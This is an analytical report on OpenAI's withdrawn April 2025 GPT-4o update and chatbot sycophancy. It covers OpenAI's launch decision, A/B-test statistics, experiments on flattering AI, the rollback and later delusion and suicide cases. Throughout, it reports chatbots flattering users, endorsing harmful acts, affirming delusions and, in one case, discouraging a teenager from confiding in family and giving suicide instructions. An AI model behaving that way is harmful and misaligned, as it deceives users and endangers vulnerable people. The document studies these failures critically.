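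The employees spoke months later, when everyone knew what had been wrong with HH, so they could easily have remembered a model that "felt off" as one that was sycophantic. Some of the people interviewed for the article had the company's approval and others insisted on anonymity, so readers can't judge what each of them was in a position to know. But three people are unlikely to misremember that a Slack channel existed, and its topic is easier to recall correctly than a passing impression.

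The employees' account is more convincing about what the testers understood. The testers specialized in tone and worked with a Model Spec that had a passage on sycophancy, so if they noticed extravagant validation, they probably thought of the word. OpenAI's sentence may well be right about what the testers entered in the formal review.

Company records could settle the matter because the channel has a creation date and its messages are timestamped. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects. If those records include the messages of April 2025 and the messages become public, they will show what the team wrote before the launch.

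### Was it reasonable to launch?

Lambert is fairly lenient about the decision to release the update. He estimates that OpenAI was weighing hundreds of measurements that looked strong against a feeling among testers that something was wrong. Models that behave a little strangely are common, and the strangeness can be very hard to pin down. Many programmers, for example, thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than the version before it. AI researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores, so trusting a gut feeling over the data goes against their habits. Lambert finds it impressive that such failures don't happen more often.

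OpenAI had some reason not to give every uneasy tester a veto over releases. Such vetoes would also block good models, and a tester who dislikes a new style may just be used to the old one. The company could also undo a bad release, as it soon did with this update.

But hundreds of good scores are weak evidence that a model lacks a fault none of them measures. The favorable user trial was also weak evidence, because people would probably like both a better model and a flattering one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one candidate in ten is badly sycophantic. Trial users approve of 90% of the sycophantic candidates and 80% of the others. Testers, judging independently, complain about 60% of the sycophantic candidates and 10% of the others. A good user trial then raises the probability that a candidate is sycophantic from 10% to 11%. If the testers also complain, the probability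 rises to 43%. With these numbers, the testers' opinion deserves far more weight than the users' approval, even though it is subjective and sometimes wrong.

By April, OpenAI also had information beyond its test results. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a series of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said the emails had put the new behavior "on our radar".

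In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may talk to a chatbot more, but it is a good reason to hesitate before treating it as good news when users come back more often.

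OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days to find out what the testers had noticed, although it presents the decision as a choice between launching and withholding it. Staff could have written a hundred bad business plans and read the replies, or run the public sycophancy tests on HH and on the version already in use. Neither account mentions a deadline that ruled this out. OpenAI had good reason not to treat the testers' unease as a final verdict, but launching without investigating it was a mistake. The mistake was worse if the team had already identified the problem as sycophancy, because the company then knew what to test for.

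### What the A/B test could have detected

Whether the A/B test could have revealed harm to users, and not just whether they liked the model, depends on what OpenAI measured and how many people took part. The company has said only that the number of participants was small.

Take the gravest harm, a mental health crisis. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that this is the rate under the old version and that the new version raises it by half, to 0.105%. Nobody knows whether HH had any such effect, so the increase is purely an assumption. Suppose also that OpenAI wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real (the test's *power*) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference (its *significance level*). The number of users it needs in each group is then approximately

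n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the old and new versions, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of users needed. With rates of 0.0007 and 0.00105, each group needs about 112,000 users.

With 10,000 people in each group, OpenAI would expect 7 cases under the old version and 10.5 under the new one. Chance often produces a gap of three or four cases when the counts are this low, so a test of this size would miss the increase about 87% of the time.

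This assumes that someone can recognize every case. Nobody could read the conversations of 224,000 people, so OpenAI would need a *classifier*, a program that flags conversations automatically. Suppose the classifier catches every real case but also wrongly flags 1% of the other users. Among 10,000 people, it would flag about 107 under the old version and 110 under the new one, nearly all of them false alarms. Random variation in the number of false alarms would make the real increase harder to detect, so each group would need about 1.4 million people.

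The same formula shows why an A/B test is so much better at measuring popularity. Every rate in the table is an assumption except the 0.07%.

| What the test counts | Old version | New version | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering replies | 10% | 20% | 200 replies |
| Users who return the next day | 50% | 52% | 9,800 users |
| Users in crisis, with perfect recognition | 0.07% | 0.105% | 112,000 users |
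| Users whom the classifier flags | 1.07% | 1.10% | 1.4 million users |

A trial with 10,000 people in each group could therefore detect a small increase in the number who came back the next day, but would probably miss a 50% rise in the number in crisis. Across 500 million weekly users, that rise would mean 175,000 more people in crisis.

ChatGPT had enough users for even the largest of these tests. Two groups of 1.4 million would have been less than 0.6% of its weekly users. But OpenAI had no count of crises to compare between the groups in its A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

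Counting crises would also have been a poor way to catch this update. Some of the delusions that people developed with ChatGPT lasted for weeks or months, so a short trial might have ended before they showed. A count also can't reveal an increase until people have been harmed. If the new version raised the rate of crises by half, a group of 1.4 million would include about 490 people in crisis who would otherwise have been well. Measuring flattery directly would have avoided both problems. If HH had doubled the share of flattering replies from 10% to 20%, OpenAI could probably have detected the change by comparing about 200 replies from each version, which it could have generated without involving users.

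## Why did trial users like a model that the public rejected within two days?

In OpenAI's A/B test, users preferred HH and came back to it more often. Two days after the full release, Altman called the model's personality annoying and promised fixes. Trial users may have liked HH partly for its better memory and better problem-solving in science, and put up with the flattery. Experiments also show that people tend to rate a flattering chatbot highly, often without seeing it as flattering.

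### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

The fullest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026). They first measured how often 11 chatbot models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The 11,587 prompts included 3,027 requests for personal advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The other 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

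The researchers counted explicit endorsements as a share of replies that took a clear side. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The models also cleared 51% of the writers the forum had condemned, and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to mean percentage points, because it lies between the gaps on the two sets that had a human comparison.

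In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone who had found no trash cans in a park asked if it had been acceptable to hang their garbage from a tree. The most popular human answer explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o replied that the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was unfortunate the park had no cans. This was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, five months older than HH, according to the study's preprint (2025).

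Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a single reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong. The first experiment (804 people) also varied the tone, from chatty to machine-like. In the second (801 people), the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

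The table shows how much the approving reply changed each rating, in points on scales that run up to seven.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right the participant felt | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
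| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the approving chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or put things right. They rated its replies 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

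The preference is modest for any one person. In the live chat, quality ratings rose by about a third of a standard deviation, an estimate worked back from the margins of error. If someone picked one participant at random from each group, the one with the approving chatbot would give the higher rating roughly 59% of the time. A test that compares averages over thousands of users can easily detect a preference of that size, so the flattering model would win even though a large minority might prefer the other one.

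It was also easier for the flattering chatbot to win higher ratings in the experiments than it was for HH in OpenAI's trial. The other chatbot in the experiments told people that they had behaved badly, and some of the difference in ratings must come from their dislike of that. The researchers did not test a neutral version, and they found that participants often took neutral replies as approval anyway. OpenAI's trial users were comparing HH with an older GPT-4o that already flattered them.

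### Why flattery can pass for objectivity

People who get flattering replies don't necessarily see them as biased. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with political arguments in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with the ordinary chatbot, one with a version that validated their views, and one with a version that questioned them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and asking about abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

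Participants preferred the validating chatbot to the one that challenged them, and considered the first unbiased and the second highly biased. After a short conversation with the validating chatbot, they held more extreme views, felt surer of them, and were more likely to think themselves better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, tested the effects of validation and the choice of facts separately. People enjoyed the validation, but the one-sided choice of facts hardened their views.

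Cheng's team also found that participants failed to notice the flattery. According to the preprint, they described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as other participants used those words for the disapproving one. In the second experiment, those who thought the adviser more objective were also swayed more. A trial user who clicked thumbs up on a flattering answer therefore probably believed that the model had judged the idea on its merits.

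People can recognize sycophancy when a researcher asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots on a questionnaire about uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement. The highly sycophantic chatbots scored 2.32 standard deviations above the less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. The chatbots were designed to be opposites, so a subtler one would be harder to spot. Still, OpenAI might have learned a lot by asking its trial users such questions, because its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side comparisons recorded only whether people liked a reply.

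### Does more flattery earn more approval?

HH had to beat a model that already flattered users, and it isn't obvious that more flattery would help. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 Americans each discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. One version was told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, one had no special instructions, one was mildly sycophantic and one was extremely sycophantic.

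The accurate version ended with the right answer 82% of the time in a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong one, against 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic. But participants who talked to it rated it lower than the ordinary version by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales. Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's Bing, made a similar observation during the April episode. *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells* (Romero, 2025) quotes him as saying that people are "ridiculously sensitive" to others' fully honest opinions of them.

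The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one on any of these ratings, so the ordinary model may already flatter people enough to get most of the approval that flattery can bring. But with about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a gain of a tenth or two of a point, which a large A/B test would find. Naveed and Fain also changed the tone and the amount of agreement together, so they can't tell whether people disliked the accurate version's tone or how much it agreed with them.

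In some experiments, flattery reduced users' trust. In 2024, María Victoria Carro compared a standard model with one designed to be more sycophantic, and people who used the sycophantic one trusted it less. Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025) interprets this as a finding about obvious sycophancy. A 2026 experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang found that sycophancy lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because users began to suspect that it was insincere. In the *Science* paper, a chatty tone also reduced the extra moral trust that approval earned, though the result was barely significant.

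These findings fit together if people reward flattery until they notice it. Romero argued on 29 April, while the rollback was under way, that users want adulation they can mistake for honesty and resent it once they see through it. That was an opinion, and no experiment has increased flattery step by step to find the point where approval starts to fall. But it would explain how the same model could please people one reply at a time and then irritate them as a group.

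### What was different in public

Nobody has tested why the public noticed what trial users apparently missed, so any explanation is an inference from how the two situations differed.

The public may have reacted differently because they knew the model had changed. Altman had just announced an update to its personality, so users could link anything odd to a date and a cause. A trial user who found ChatGPT unusually gushing would have had little reason to suspect a new model, and friends who checked would mostly have been using the old one. The suddenness of the change may also have mattered, since the public could compare Friday's ChatGPT with the one they had used all week. But it can't be the whole explanation, because trial users had also moved from an old version to a new one.

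The number of users also mattered. Suppose one user in a thousand disliked the flattery enough to write about it. In a trial of 10,000 people, that is ten users, too few for their thumbs-down clicks to change the average much. Among 500 million weekly users, it is half a million, and a few hundred good posts are enough to cause a scandal. An A/B test can therefore be right that people like a model on average, even when the people who dislike it most have valid complaints.

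Anyone who doubted the story of the soggy cereal cafe could also invent an equally bad business, ask the model about it, and have an answer within a minute. This test works because the person already knows what an honest reply would be. Most people ask ChatGPT about plans they believe in, which makes it hard for them to tell flattery from a sound assessment.

Users who compare replies can detect flattery that none of them could detect alone. VentureBeat reproduced a reply that put the user's IQ "easily in the 130–145 range" and above about 98% of people. As far as that user knew, the estimate could have been right. But if a dozen strangers post similar estimates, most of those estimates must be wrong.

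Finally, the people who read the screenshots weren't the ones being praised. The *Science* experiments offer indirect evidence that this matters. The forum's readers, judging the four disputes from outside, had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Participants who imagined themselves as the writer gave higher marks to the reply that disagreed with this verdict than to the one that agreed. A direct test would have outsiders rate the same replies, but the pattern fits the conjecture by Shapira's team that people judge answers to their own questions less well than bystanders do.

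Users may also have tired of the praise over time. Goldman's pleasure in it, for example, didn't last. A compliment loses its value when every message gets one, and a rating of a single reply can't capture this. OpenAI conceded after the rollback that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time", and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But the public rejected HH within a weekend, so gradual fatigue can't explain much of the first reaction. Sharing probably explains more, because it let people compare replies and see them from the outside, which is harder in a private conversation.

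### Who complained

The complaints came mostly from vocal, experienced users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH. The people whose posts spread furthest included a former head of OpenAI, the chief of another AI company and several programmers. Many of them knew the word "sycophancy" and how to test for the behaviour. They also had an audience, and by 30 April Willison had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

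Romero describes them as an influential minority who want a chatbot to challenge them, and guesses that the majority accept flattery as long as it isn't too blatant. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy*, a newsletter from the week of the rollback, expressed concern that "lots of users seemed to like the sycophancy". Neither drew on a survey, but the trial results and the experiments are consistent with both accounts.

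Many complaints were about usefulness. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that Reddit users found a chatbot that agrees with everything almost useless. These users wanted criticism of their code or drafts and weren't getting it. Some also warned that the same behavior might endanger someone in a crisis, but they were mostly speaking on behalf of other people.

Probably few of the people who complained were themselves at risk, though nobody has measured this. A person who believes that ChatGPT has confirmed their divine mission has no reason to complain about it. The people who wrote to Altman in March were in a somewhat similar position and weren't complaining. In the experiments, too, people who had just received unwarranted approval found the chatbot fair and wanted to use it again.

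### How Reddit users say they detect it

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) is the largest study of users' own accounts. The researchers searched Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, which has about 11 million members, for 73 keywords. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments, written by 54,014 people between July and December 2025. They read the material for recurring themes, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

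Users described several ways of detecting sycophancy. Some recognized stock phrases, such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect" before the answer to a routine programming question. Others relied on what they already knew. A startup founder proposed deliberately bad ideas and got approval for all of them, and some people pretended to be somebody else. Users also asked Claude or Gemini the same question, looked things up in books or compared different versions of ChatGPT. Others asked the same thing twice with a different slant and saw the answer reverse.

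All of these methods except spotting stock phrases require something outside the conversation, such as a known answer, a second source or a second phrasing. Someone who asks one sincere question and reads one reply has none of these. Much ordinary use is like this, and presumably much of the use in OpenAI's trial was too.

Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.46% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 9.96% expressed positive ones. Some users said the validation had helped them through trauma or isolation, and one who worked in mental health defended GPT-4o's manner as good practice. Nearly 8% of the discussion was about custom instructions for making ChatGPT less agreeable.

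The percentages are rough. The 73 keywords include "letter", "press", "attitude" and "conversation", which will match many unrelated posts, and a word list can't detect sarcasm. Reddit's users are also younger, more Western and more technical than the public. Still, the near tie suggests that both camps were substantial.

The study is weaker evidence about April, since its earliest posts come two months after the rollback. By then many users had learned from the scandal what to look for. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and some users campaigned to get it back, which probably added to the praise. One user recalled that the April release "maintained objectivity" and thought the flattery had begun with the versions after May. This user may have meant the version that OpenAI restored at the end of April, but Altman had called that one sycophantic too. People seem much better at noticing that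 a chatbot has changed than at remembering how it used to behave.

Two other accounts bear on which users complain. One user with health anxiety did object, because ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and made the spiral worse, so vulnerable people sometimes recognize the problem themselves. Another user was sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it, and lost that confidence only when other people began saying that the chatbot was built to please. These public complaints came too late to help much, and the user lost all motivation and gave up.

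### The warnings before 25 April

Users had been complaining about GPT-4o for weeks before HH came out. The programmer Goedecke recalls in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had mocked the flattery in OpenAI's models for months. Goedecke had already advised users to pretend that someone else had written their work. Complaints became more frequent after the 27 March update, which produced the version called GG. eWeek described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes about a chatbot that was relentlessly chipper and didn't push back on even the worst ideas. Romero first noticed careful warnings from an anonymous X account called Near, then saw others join in over about ten days.

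The press had also reported the problem. Creative Collaboration's article about annoyed users is dated 21 April, three days before the first users received HH. It also mentions a 12 February interview in which members of OpenAI's Model Behavior team told *The Verge* that getting rid of sycophancy was a priority and that they wanted future versions to behave "more like a thoughtful colleague than a people pleaser". This makes it even harder to believe that the same team failed to recognize sycophancy in HH two months later.

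These warnings, like the March emails to Altman, had little visible effect. OpenAI left GG in place and then released something worse. The emails understandably didn't cause alarm, since they were ecstatic, and a company has to read praise with some suspicion to find a problem in it. The complaints on Reddit and X were clear, but they were about an irritating habit in a product whose usage was growing, and irritated users who keep coming back look the same as satisfied ones in usage figures.

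The weeks under GG also help narrow down why HH caused a scandal. GG too had hundreds of millions of users, anyone could reproduce its replies, and people posted screenshots of them, yet in four weeks it drew only grumbling and a few articles. HH caused a crisis in two days, most likely because it was more extreme and arrived all at once. If OpenAI had reached the same level of flattery through ten small updates, each version would have seemed much like the last, and users might have gone on grumbling.

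### What complaints measure

A wave of complaints mainly measures how far a product has moved from what its most demanding users expect. It works well for detecting faults that appear suddenly, look ridiculous to outsiders and are easy to reproduce. It is much less useful for measuring how much harm a model does, because the people harmed may be content or may not know they are being harmed.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how this can happen, using a simple puzzle. Participants tried to discover the hidden rule behind sets of numbers, which was that all of them were even. Of those who saw random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% worked it out, nearly five times the success rate of people who got their examples from an ordinary GPT chatbot. People using the ordinary chatbot did no better than people using one instructed to confirm whatever they already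 believed. The ordinary chatbot's examples contained no falsehoods, so participants had nothing to object to, but the examples never included the numbers that would have shown a participant that their guess was too narrow.

Other harms take longer than a weekend to develop. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (2026), ran five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Unlike Cheng's team, they included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking a side. The sycophantic chatbot immediately gave people emotional support and raised their self-esteem, but over time they found dealing with other people harder and less enjoyable. Someone in that position would probably rate the chatbot well and might blame their friends for the change.

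Sycophancy sometimes harms people who aren't users. In the live-chat experiment, participants became less willing to apologize to a real friend, relative or colleague after the chatbot told them they were in the right. That person never saw the conversation and had no reason to think a chatbot was involved.

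## What did the rollback leave in place?

The rollback returned ChatGPT's users to GG, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had first released on 27 March. In its notice of 29 April, OpenAI called it "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". GG was more balanced than HH, the update OpenAI had withdrawn, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also one of the "last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic.

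OpenAI could have gone back to a version from before the March update, but that update had made GPT-4o better at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. An older version might well have flattered less, but OpenAI still had no finished test for sycophancy, so it couldn't measure that benefit as it could the losses. Much the same gap in measurement had led it to release HH a few days before.

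Restoring GG was a sensible choice for an emergency. It had run for four weeks with hundreds of millions of users, so engineers knew that the service could handle it and roughly how the public would react. Keeping it as the default for three more months, until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August, is harder to defend. OpenAI did say at the end of April that it was testing further fixes, so GPT-4o may have changed somewhat over the summer.

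HH was in use for about five days. GG, with whatever fixes OpenAI added to it, was the default for about 128 days, 28 of them before HH and 100 after. Suppose, for illustration, that HH did ten times as much harm per day as GG. Its five days would then equal 50 days of GG, and GG would still account for about 70% of the total harm. The version that caused the scandal may therefore have done much less harm than the one that replaced it, because people used it for only a few days.

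### Was ChatGPT fixed?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, evidently didn't think the rollback had settled the matter. Nine days after it, he worried in a LessWrong post, written as sjadler, that preventing AI misbehavior might be "way harder than today's world can manage". He had tested ChatGPT's sycophancy himself. In the subtitle of his article, as listed in the *'GPT-4 nonfiction' directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, he called the results "extremely weird" and said we are "a long way from making AI behave".

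Later tests used longer conversations. In the summer of 2025 the independent developer Sam Paech published Spiral-Bench, in which one language model plays a suggestible user and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns. The Decoder quotes one of GPT-4o's replies: "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake." Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o on the test, which surprised OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin.

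Spiral-Bench reaches the models through an *API*, the connection that programmers use, while most people type into the ChatGPT website or app. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested both routes in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They wrote 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, UFOs and delusions of grandeur, and had the model Kimi K2 continue each conversation as the user. For the website tests, they had research assistants copy the messages back and forth by hand. They graded every reply for four good behaviors, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattering the user or treating a delusion as true, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

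On the website, GPT-4o produced three times as much bad behavior per turn as GPT-5, weighted by the strength of each instance. The two models scored much more alike on good behavior. For example, they suggested outside help about equally often, although GPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn of a twenty-turn conversation.

The sample was small, with 14 conversations per model and route (API or website), and the two human graders agreed only moderately. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior as on the website and suggested outside help a fortieth as often, even though OpenAI offered that API version for developers to evaluate the chat model. Kirgis and colleagues also found that one API model's behavior reversed completely between two tests two months apart. A bad score for GPT-4o on an automated benchmark may therefore overstate how badly it behaved with ordinary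 users.

These tests took place after GPT-5 came out, so they describe the version of GPT-4o that paying users had by then, not necessarily the one the rollback had restored as it was in May. But they suggest that the model still tended to encourage delusions months after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update.

### What came to light over the summer

HH's flattery became a public scandal within two days, but the more serious problems took months to emerge. Kirgis and colleagues describe a few early reports of harm from heavy chatbot use, followed by a sharp increase in the summer of 2025.

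One of the best documented cases began just after the rollback. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian, spent 21 days in May talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a form of mathematics that could take down the internet. ChatGPT advised him to warn national security agencies. Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness and broke free of the belief with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. The experience left him shaken and feeling betrayed. HH can't have caused this case, because OpenAI had already withdrawn it.

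Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe other cases from that spring and summer. ChatGPT assured a mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension, and it told a New York accountant that his world was a computer simulation. By November 2025, *The New York Times* had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

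Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before the first users received HH. He had signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork, and in March he began talking to it about suicide. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it occasionally suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, near the end, gave him practical instructions. A profile on the website of Edelson, his parents' law firm, says he had described numbness and depression to the chatbot for months.

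The public learned of Raine's case in August, when his parents sued OpenAI. Reporters found many of the other cases, and Adler published an analysis of the full Brooks conversations in October. Complaints from the people affected played a smaller part than they had in April. Brooks spoke out only after he had stopped believing what ChatGPT told him, and Raine had died before his case became public.

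OpenAI was slowly reaching similar conclusions from its research with MIT, the April episode, and reports from users. Altman acknowledged on X that there could be "serious problems" for a tiny share of users who were mentally fragile. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this might understate the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable to constant validation, and they make up 5 to 15% of the population according to some studies. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, presented his team's work on vulnerable users to the rest of the company. Afterward, colleagues came to him with stories about their relatives and friends.

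In October OpenAI published its first estimates of how common such problems were. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed "potentially heightened levels ..." With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

### What the figures say about cause

None of these numbers shows how many crises ChatGPT caused. The Times counted only the cases its reporters could find, and its count can't show how many of the 50 people would have fallen ill anyway.

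Epidemiologists find that roughly 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. At that rate, the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025 would have 125,000 first episodes a year, or about 2,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of them would have been using ChatGPT as they became ill, and some would have told it about their delusions. So 50 cases are far too few to show that psychosis became more common, but they are also no evidence that it didn't, since a newspaper will find only a small fraction of the cases.

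The individual conversations are better evidence than the total. A transcript can show whether the user or the chatbot first introduced a belief, and what the chatbot wrote when the user had doubts. Brooks had no earlier illness, and a second chatbot, Gemini, helped him out of his delusion. Both facts suggest that ChatGPT's replies had helped to sustain it. But this is one case with no comparison, and he might have recovered without Gemini.

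OpenAI's estimates are more systematic, but they don't help much in judging GG or HH. Heidecke's team analyzed a sample of conversations from after the release of GPT-5, when GPT-4o was no longer the default. The 0.07% figure therefore applies to ChatGPT with a safer default model. The figure for May could have been higher, or about the same if most of these people already had symptoms before they used ChatGPT.

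It is also hard to know what OpenAI counted. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) criticizes the company for not describing its method in detail or explaining why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. Small errors matter more when a condition is this rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, most of the published figure. The method could also have missed people who hid their symptoms or never mentioned them. OpenAI also warned that future figures "may not be directly comparable to past ones", so a lower number next year wouldn't necessarily mean fewer people were in trouble.

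A better estimate would need a comparison group, and OpenAI's own records may contain one. If the company randomly assigned users to the two versions in its A/B test, as is usual, and kept their conversations, it could look for signs of distress in both groups. It could do the same for all users in the weeks before, during and after HH. Both comparisons might well miss harms that develop slowly. Comparing users before and after the March update would cover a longer period, though anything else that changed that month would make the result harder to interpret. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any of these comparisons.

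The dates rule out some explanations. HH can't have contributed to Raine's death, and GG can't fully explain it, because Raine had begun to confide in ChatGPT well before GG came out. The strange emails to Altman also date from March. If ChatGPT contributed to these cases, the cause must be partly in traits GPT-4o had before the April update, or in ChatGPT's design more generally. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which is a different fault from flattery. The two faults can make each other worse, since flattery gives people a reason to keep talking.

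### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the menu for most users. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among its improvements. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the movement to save GPT-4o, reports that OpenAI had the model write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

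Many users were furious. They had received no warning, and some had lost a tool they relied on for work. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit reactions to new models, quotes one person who had used GPT-4o to critique fiction and found it "genuinely sharp" because it picked up symbolism and irony without being asked. This user wrote that GPT-5 pretended to have read the story. Another described GPT-5 as "a Stepford version of what it used to be". A third wrote "World feels semi-acceptable again" after discovering that older models were still available deep in the settings.

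Others said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Some had considered themselves to be in a romantic relationship with GPT-4o. Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

Public complaints forced OpenAI to withdraw one version of GPT-4o in April and to bring the model back in August. Both times, the company was responding to people who were loud, numerous and easy to find. The August protesters had a reasonable grievance about the lack of notice, and nothing suggests that most of them were unwell. A model that reads fiction well is also worth keeping. But OpenAI couldn't learn from their protests whether the model was safe for the small group it might harm, and some of the people most attached to it may have belonged to that group.

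OpenAI also had commercial reasons to listen. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote in his message that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That same month, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began to relax some restrictions. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

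OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, six months after restoring it. This time it gave users about two weeks' notice, explaining in late January that most of them had moved on to GPT-5.2. Users again protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one of their pleas became the title of a research paper, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), but OpenAI did not reverse the decision. On 17 February it also removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API model that had tracked the version in ChatGPT and through which developers had first received the March update. Some 2024 versions of GPT-4o remained available to developers.

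### What the lawsuits allege

Raine's parents filed their wrongful-death suit in a California state court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and offered to write a note for him. More suits followed in November, and by the end of that month OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths. In a statement about the Raine case, OpenAI said it would respond to the specific allegations and seek only information relevant to the facts.

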